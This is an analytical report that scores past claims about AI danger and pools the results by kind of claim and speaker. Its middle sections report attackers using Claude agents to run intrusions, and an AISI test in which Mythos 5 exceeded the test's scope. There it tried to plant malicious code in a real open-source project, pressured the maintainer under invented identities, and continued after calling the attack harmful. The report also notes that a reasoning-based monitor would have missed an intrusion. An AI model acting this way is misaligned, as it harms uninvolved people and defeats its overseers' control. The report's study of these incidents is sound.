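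Anthropic acknowledged in June that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. It said many partners were also using the model to write patches, and it planned to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

A fix also creates a new danger, because attackers can learn from it what the flaw was. Users who have not installed the fix remain exposed, as in the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3. Finding and fixing many flaws therefore protects people only if they install updates quickly.

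### Intrusions run by AI

The first well-documented case of AI carrying out most of a hacking campaign predates Mythos Preview. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

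In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic wrote that this way of working had since spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. One espionage group, which Anthropic linked to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt any detected programs. Defenders usually slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, but this group could replace a tool with little human effort.

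Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used Claude in several large thefts. One of the criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same person collected login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. CyberScoop also mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits.

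Anthropic argued that these cases had removed the gap between state-sponsored hackers and lone operators. In a study of 832 banned accounts, it similarly found that skill at organising AI agents, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

The cases show that AI can run much of an intrusion against real victims. They are weaker evidence that AI lets attackers do more than they could without it, because ShinyHunters stole data on a large scale before it used AI, and Anthropic did not compare the group's attacks with similar ones by people working without AI.

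All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models. The one case of misuse it found involving them was illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. This suggests that restricted access and filters have worked so far. But attackers did serious damage without the models Anthropic was most worried about, and withholding Mythos Preview could not have prevented that.

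The threat report covers activity up to August. Among the major attacks of autumn 2026, the break-ins at South Korean financial companies have the clearest link to AI. CrowdStrike identified the attacker's tools, which is much stronger evidence than an official's suspicion or the speed of an attack. The tools included GLM-5.3, so this is the kind of spread Anthropic had warned about, though nobody has shown that weaker models would have failed.

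The size of an attack does not show that AI was used, because criminals were stealing millions of records long before language models could write code. Investigators often cannot see which tools an attacker used, so without chat records, recovered programs or the attacker's account with an AI company, a claim that AI was responsible is usually a guess.

### Mythos 5's conduct in a July test

Within four months, the behaviour of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, weakened the April reassurance about misbehaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge that AISI gave seven models on a simulated network in late July 2026. In 10 of the runs, a model took action against real people or organisations unconnected to the test.

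| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused to accept the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases the outcome depended on somebody being alert.

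AISI had made the behaviour easier by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters, as was normal for such tests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, but Mythos 5 behaved the same way in other runs with correct instructions. The nine runs were not fully independent, because some later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online.

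The main question was whether Mythos 5 believed its targets were part of the simulation, as it often wrote in its reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI's researchers restarted the most serious run from a summary of the model's earlier work, with every response from the internet simulated. They then edited the summary to include facts showing that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

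After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A false belief about the target therefore can't fully explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task.

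Five of the other six models in this experiment also attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm. However, these experiments were simulations, and a model that suspects this may behave differently than it would with real people.

On 30 July, Anthropic described three earlier intrusions by its models, which also took place during hacking tests, as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. It withdrew that judgment in a longer assessment on 9 September, writing that it should not have relied on what the models said they believed. It now attributed the intrusions to biased reasoning and recklessness. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

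Anthropic said its pre-release tests had found Mythos 5's behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8, but acknowledged in September that they had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One type of monitor would also have missed Mythos 5's earlier intrusion, because it judged from the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards in Anthropic's public products would have blocked the intrusion.

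The search that followed found an older case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test. This happened three months before the April report, but Anthropic did not find out until August. The April report had cited the absence of warning signs in models such as Opus 4.6 as reassurance. That argument was about hidden long-term goals, and Anthropic found no sign of any in the January case, where the model was trying to finish its task. But Anthropic had missed a serious event for seven months, so an absence of warning signs was weaker evidence than it seemed in April.

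Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of AISI's 43 runs. By then, the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It had paused some outside hacking tests while it tightened security. The pause may have prevented another accident, but it also kept AISI from checking Anthropic's claim of improvement before the release.

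The April report's "very low" rating applied to Mythos Preview, so a successor's behaviour cannot contradict it. There is better evidence for the report's warnings than for its reassurance. Anthropic wrote that the model would sometimes take worrying actions to get past obstacles, and that Anthropic's standards would not be good enough for more capable models. Mythos 5 fits both warnings. The harm fell far short of the catastrophe mentioned in the system card, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still argued that the expected harm from known misbehaviour was low.

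### Scores

All these scores are provisional, because Mythos Preview is only eight months old. Undated claims about it are due for their first score in April 2028. Anthropic's decision to withhold the model is a policy judgment, so it gets no score.

| Claim | Who said it | Date | First score | Score today | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview can find and exploit serious flaws in major software | Anthropic | April 2026 | Due April 2028 | Borne out | Repaired examples; partners' findings; AISI's tests |
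| Such abilities will soon spread to other developers | Anthropic | April 2026 | Due April 2028 | Borne out | GPT-5.5 within weeks; GLM-5.3 within months |
| Without safeguards, AI could make cyberattacks much more frequent and destructive | Anthropic | April 2026 | Due April 2028 | Not borne out so far | More exploited flaws and AI-run intrusions, but no measure of AI's effect on total damage |
| Project Glasswing will help give defenders a lasting advantage | Anthropic | April 2026 | Due April 2028 | Cannot be scored | Many flaws found, but only 217 marked fixed in the public ledger |
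| Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own | AISI | April 2026 | Due April 2028 | Borne out | A newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts |
| The announcement was overblown | Marcus | April 2026 | Due April 2028 | Cannot be scored | Tests confirmed the ability; restrictions make the danger of a wide release hard to judge |
| Cheaper models can reproduce the findings | AISLE | April 2026 | Due April 2028 | Cannot be scored | They analysed selected code and did not search whole programs |
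| China will have an equivalent in five or six months | Forecast quoted in Fortune | April 2026 | Borne out (October 2026) | Borne out | GLM-5.3, judged on its ability to build attacks |
| Early fears were overstated | Reuters analysis | May 2026 | Due April 2028 | Cannot be scored | No agreed level of feared harm; rival models had only begun to appear |
| Many other companies will have models of this class in 6 to 12 months | Anthropic | June 2026 | Due June 2027 | Not borne out so far | Clear evidence for only two companies |
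| The risk of serious harm from misbehaviour by Mythos Preview is very low | Anthropic | April 2026 | Due April 2028 | Cannot be scored | No such harm known, but Anthropic missed an earlier model's intrusion for seven months |
| Anthropic's methods could fail to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced models | Anthropic | April 2026 | Due April 2028 | Not borne out so far | Mythos 5's conduct was serious but not catastrophic |
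| Mythos 5 behaves about as well as Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Mid-2026 | Due mid-2028 | Contradicted for recklessness in hacking tests | AISI's July test; Anthropic's later simulations |

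## Which errors recur across the cases

The seven case tables contain 92 claims. Pooling their scores can show whether some kinds of claim have failed more often than others, but it can't give a failure rate for danger assessments in general. The cases are prominent ones rather than a random sample, so they leave out accurate but unremarkable forecasts about forgotten models. Many of the claims also come from a few documents, including eight from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.

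### The pooled scores

| Claims | Total | Borne out | Borne out late | Not borne out so far | Contradicted | Cannot be scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92 | 40 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 25 |
| Warnings | 64 | 32 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| Reassurances | 28 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| About capability | 50 | 23 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| About misuse or other harm | 42 | 17 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| By developers | 44 | 19 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
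| By critics and other outside specialists | 37 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| By commentators | 11 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The scores are as of December 2026 and include provisional ones. The capability row covers anything a test could settle, such as how a model behaves or how much it helps a novice. Developers include people at one company who judged another's models, as Amodei did with DeepSeek. Commentators are journalists, politicians, school officials and the IT managers in BlackBerry's survey.

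Some claims could go in more than one row. In 2019 Lipton and Zelikman both predicted that others would soon match GPT-2. Lipton's forecast counts as a reassurance because he meant that the model was nothing special, and Zelikman's counts as a warning because he was arguing for caution.

Among the claims that can be scored, 37 of 53 warnings (70%) and 9 of 14 reassurances (64%) came true, on time or late. With so few reassurances, that difference is too small to be meaningful. The three groups of speakers also did about equally well.

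The clearest difference between reassurances and warnings is that half of the reassurances cannot be scored, compared with only about one in six warnings. This is partly because the scoring rules make a reassurance harder to confirm than a warning. All five contradicted reassurances were about capability. None of the 14 reassurances about misuse or other harm has been contradicted, but 10 of them cannot be scored. A claim that a model will do no harm is therefore unlikely to be proved wrong.

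### Warnings that came too early or predicted too much

Twelve warnings were first scored "not borne out so far". Six, all made before April 2023, have since come true. They include the four malicious uses of GPT-2 that OpenAI warned about, which Jack Clark later admitted had taken far longer than he expected. Five are still open, and one, that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, is now contradicted.

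But 26 other warnings had already come true when they were first scored, and 11 of those were about misuse or other harm. For example, Marcus's forecast of a first chatbot-related death and the senators' prediction that criminals would adopt Llama were both on time. Warnings are sometimes early, but most of those that came true did so promptly.

The late successes are also less impressive because the warnings had no deadline, so they could come true in any later year and often with any later model. Fake news, impersonation, faked posts and spam cover a large share of the harm anyone could do with a text generator, so some match was likely eventually. Even so, the warnings about mass radicalization by unguarded models and a cascade of automated propaganda are still unconfirmed after more than five years.

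The evidence that warnings overstate scale is stronger. Of the 16 warnings that are contradicted or not borne out so far, about half concern an amount, such as how much other speech machine-written text would drown out or how many novices would finish a laboratory task. CSET was right that people could write persuasive propaganda with GPT-3, but the cascade of propaganda it thought possible has not arrived.

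Assessors have also underestimated or overlooked dangers. OpenAI understated how much better GPT-4 was at hacking than earlier models, and its launch post for ChatGPT didn't mention emotional reliance, which may now affect more than a million users.

Publicity may explain some of the exaggeration, since strong warnings make better headlines than mild ones. The tables include the headlines that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, that the college essay was dead, and that AI was spreading expert-level virology skills. None of these claims has been confirmed, and the first and third overstated the evidence. Restrictions may also have kept some harms small, particularly for GPT-3.

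### What people have done with the models

Surveys of observed misuse help check earlier predictions. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They recorded the tactics in each case and, where they could, the goal. The shares below are of tactics, so a case involving several tactics can count more than once.

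| Goal | Share |
|---|---|
| Swaying opinion | 27% |
| Making money from products and services | 21% |
| Scams and fraud | 18% |
| Research, mostly into weaknesses in AI systems | 15% |
| Harassment | 6% |
| Terrorism and extremism | 2% |
| Cyberattacks | 1% |

OpenAI's 2019 list matches this table fairly well, since it included political deception, impersonation and fraud. Its main omission was making money. Much of that category was content farming, which means mass-producing cheap articles, books and advertisements, and some was the sale of fake sexual images. Hacking hardly appears in the table, although many warnings from 2023 onwards were about it.

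Marchal and colleagues counted 258 uses of text, images, audio and video in their survey, and only 78 were text. Impersonation mostly relied on cloned voices and faked video. Journalists also notice a fake politician more readily than a hacker's improved program, so the table shows which misuse became visible rather than which did the most damage.

#### Skill and ease of use

Clark thought OpenAI had misjudged GPT-2 by imagining attackers as skilled as its own staff. The surveys support his view. Marchal and colleagues found that most misuse cases took minimal technical expertise and that many of the tactics were older than generative AI.

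Guru and colleagues studied 832 Claude accounts used by hackers. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Hackers used about two-thirds of the accounts to develop malware, but only 6.5% to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The accounts in that 6.5% were riskier on average. In its September report, Anthropic describes a data thief whose automated system searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys. The same thief accidentally exposed the address of one of their own servers.

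This bias is much weaker in later warnings. Solaiman and colleagues, Schneier and Europol all expected models to help people with little skill. The biological weapons warnings were also mostly about novices, and they may have made the opposite error, because novices with AI gained little in the laboratory while experts might gain more. News reports and lists of banned accounts probably include too few skilled attackers, because careless ones are easier to catch.

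#### Malice and ordinary use

The case tables contain 18 warnings about deliberate misuse and five about harm to a model's own users, such as excessive trust or lost learning. Ten of the 18 misuse warnings came true. All five warnings about harm to users came true, though the role of chatbots in the deaths is disputed.

A survey of incidents supports the same conclusion. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 entries from the AI Incident Database and found that unreliable output and bias were the most common failures. It adds that academic papers often focus too much on deliberate attacks. However, its incidents go back to 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, and it calls misuse the most prevalent threat from generative AI in particular.

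Developers' model cards have the opposite problem and give malicious use too little attention. So it is the public debate about famous releases, the source of the case tables, that neglects ordinary use. One reason is that malicious use makes a better story than a student who stops learning. Another is that it was hard to measure how people would come to rely on chatbots before many people had them.

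Later threat reports suggest that even people who deliberately misuse models have mostly used them to do familiar things faster. According to WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025 and mostly found them improving existing tactics. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly describes attackers saving time on research, deception and malware. The AI-run intrusions of 2026 fit this pattern less well, since agents now do work that used to need a team.

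#### Demonstrations and real use

Researchers often show that an attack is possible before any criminal has tried it, and readers can mistake the demonstration for a real attack. Readers made this mistake about GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker, and ESET initially took a university prototype for criminal ransomware. In the survey by Marchal and colleagues, almost all the attacks on AI systems themselves, such as tricks that make a chatbot ignore its instructions, were research demonstrations. The only two from real use were a tool that artists used to stop AI companies from copying their work and an uncensored chatbot.

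Attackers later did what other demonstrations had shown was possible. Europol's specialists wrote phishing messages with ChatGPT in 2023, and criminals did the same. After Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, attackers used a Chinese model of similar hacking ability against South Korean companies. Assessors are right to rely on demonstrations, because a warning issued only after there are victims would be of little use, but they make a mistake when they infer from a demonstration how often the attack will happen.

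Researchers can narrow the gap by testing more of the crime. The UK's AI Security Institute points out that fraudsters hide what they do and that reports often omit which model the fraudsters used. It therefore built long tasks that imitate romance scams, chief executive impersonation and identity theft, each with attackers of varying skill. These tasks are closer to real fraud than a single request for an email, but they still can't be used to measure the number of victims.

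### Reassurances and the pace of progress

Only two of the five contradicted reassurances came from mistaking a model's present failures for permanent limits. LeCun argued that errors would stop language models from giving long correct answers, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought language models would not match a top team of virologists until after 2030. The other three reassurances were wrong about existing models or samples. Zhang underrated GPT-2's samples, OpenAI underrated GPT-4's hacking ability, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5 behaved about as well as its predecessor.

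Several reassurances avoided the error because they explicitly applied only to the models of the time. Mouton and colleagues said only that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of 2023, and OpenAI said GPT-4 could "probably not yet" copy itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that propagandists lack readers has held up longer because it didn't depend on the model being weak.

Reassurances about a model's capabilities may look worse than other reassurances partly because tests can contradict them. Forecasting contests offer a fairer comparison because the organisers fix the questions beforehand and record every answer.

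#### Forecasting contests

In mid-2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to forecast how well language models would do on two difficult tests. MATH has problems from high school mathematics competitions, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. When MATH was introduced that January, the best model scored about 7%. Superforecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model reached 50%, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower than theirs. On MMLU, the superforecasters expected 57%, and the result was 68%.

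When Steinhardt made new forecasts a year later, both results fell near the middle of the range he had expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at four results in AI, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance and specialists 24.6%. Better models raised all four scores together, so this is closer to one large error than to four. The participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide, so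 they did not underrate all new technology.

Newer forecasts are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 respondents, most of them early in their careers in AI. Three-quarters of the respondents saw more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
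| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological risk rating from "medium" to "high", which it did. This is weaker evidence that capabilities exceeded their expectations, because OpenAI first applied the higher rating as a precaution.

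Progress in 2026 again outran most forecasts. In spring, specialists on another Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted the length of software task that models would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR credited Mythos Preview with 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. One prediction scored in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) was that AI would not play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a ten-year-old that year, but by June Anthropic's Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

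The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd, who had also been too cautious, suggests this is because early scores on a hard test tend to double at a steady rate, so a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as long as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a gain of two percentage points and expects two more each time will underestimate later scores by a growing margin.

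Forecasts have sometimes overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an unusually rapid advance towards superhuman AI, but the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Test scores can also exaggerate useful ability, because developers train for popular tests and organisers tend to pick tests on which models have plenty of room to improve. Even so, underestimating capability is the error with the strongest evidence in the record.

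### Underestimating capability while overestimating harm

People can underestimate a model's capabilities and still overestimate the harm it will do, because harm requires more than a capable model. Suppose an attacker must also have access to the model, get better results with it than with existing methods, and get past the defenders. If a forecaster gives the model a 30% chance of being capable enough and each of the other three conditions a 90% chance, the predicted chance of harm is about 22%. If the model turns out to be fully capable but the other conditions have only a 40% chance each, the true chance is about 6%.

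The virology forecasts show both errors in one field, because experts expected slower progress on a written test and more success in the laboratory than occurred. *What 2026 Looks Like*, a longer forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021 as a year-by-year story, shows the same pattern. Kokotajlo later led the work on *AI 2027*. His story correctly described chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then groups of cooperating agents. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous and 7 wrong.

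Daniel Kokotajlo's main error was predicting that a surge in AI propaganda would split the internet into separate ideological camps. "I think I basically missed this," he told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that governments and political campaigns had adopted the technology more slowly than he had feared. He also thought the effect could be as large as he had predicted but unnoticed, because bot farm operators don't publish their results.

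Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that this is a general pattern. Forecasters can extend a smooth curve of model performance, but no such curve exists for politics or culture. Nardo's other example is the prediction in *AI 2027* that China would bring its AI laboratories under central control by mid-2026, when in fact the country's leading AI companies still compete with each other.

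The effects of AI don't always lag behind expectations, however. Epoch AI's respondents underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half, and Kokotajlo expected hundreds of millions of people to use chatbots in 2026, but over a billion do. Propagandists seem to have adopted the technology more slowly than forecasters expected. Hacking had also lagged, but it may be starting to outpace expectations, since forecasters underestimated models' scores in 2025 and real attackers were using agents within the year.

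### Crying wolf

Critics often accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf. Kevin Roose, the columnist who had published his conversation with Bing's chatbot, said that companies keep releasing systems, the world doesn't end, and people stop listening to the warnings. Others cite GPT-2, the pause letter and the extinction statement as false alarms.

Advocates reply that few of them made a dated prediction that failed, and the case tables support them. Eight of the 64 warnings had a date. Six of those dates have passed, and four of the six warnings came true. The two that did not were Amodei's warning that AI might supply all the missing knowledge for a biological weapon and the forecast that 27% of novices with AI would complete the laboratory tasks. None of the eight predicted a catastrophe that didn't happen. The pause letter and the extinction statement contained no forecast of disaster,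 and OpenAI's concern was that GPT-2 could be used for fake news and spam.

A run of harmless releases also counts much less against a modest warning than against a confident one. If each of ten new models has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, there is about a 60% chance that none of them will. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of no disasters falls to about one in a thousand.

But a weakness in the advocates' defence is that nine of the 12 warnings rated "not borne out so far" set no deadline, so most of the 12 could keep that rating for decades. Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction has no date, and the only way to test it is to build the AI it warns about. Sceptics can fairly refuse to credit warnings that no event could count against. The same objection applies to LeCun's statement that superhuman AI is "many years" away.

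Some advocates also invited the charge by proposing strict rules for models that turned out to be ordinary. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, classed models trained with 10^23 to 10^26 arithmetic operations as potential threats to humanity if seriously misaligned. It wanted outside audits and a commitment to withdraw any model that its makers could not prove trustworthy. The largest version of Llama 2 was already above the lower limit and free to download. This was a policy proposal rather than a forecast, but people who keep hearing such proposals may reasonably start to discount them.

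A good forecasting record doesn't show who is right about catastrophe either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The charge will become easier to test as newer warnings reach their deadlines. The first is Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents, which has a 2027 deadline.

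### Whether developers gain from sounding dangerous

A company that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Critics complained about this with GPT-2 in 2019 and again with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced while the company was expected to go public. In one test, Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into full working attacks 72% of the time. Nearly all those attacks relied on the same two flaws, and without them the rate fell to 4.4%. Anthropic disclosed both figures, but a reader who saw only the first would overestimate the model.

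Of developers' 27 warnings, 16 came true (59%), compared with 21 of the 37 from everyone else (57%). If developers regularly exaggerated danger for publicity, their warnings should have failed more often than other people's. Many of their successful warnings also described faults that would put off a customer, such as GPT-4's brittle safeguards and its tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer. But developers know their own models better than outsiders do, so if they were equally careful, they should have been right more often.

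In Epoch AI's survey, some respondents gave low forecasts for the hacking test because they thought laboratories would be reluctant to publish a high score, which might bring more scrutiny. But the laboratories reported high scores, which counts against the idea that they hide danger. They could have done so either to be honest about the danger or to advertise their models.

Company leaders' claims about future progress have also been less exaggerated than their critics thought. Todd found the leaders slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Other groups were mostly too cautious.

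Developers have at least as much reason to call their products safe as to call them dangerous. Of their 14 reassurances about their own models or safeguards, five were borne out, two were contradicted, and seven cannot be scored, often because only the developer could have collected the evidence. A commercial motive does not prove either kind of claim false, but it is a reason to want an outside test. AISI provided one for Mythos Preview within days of the announcement.
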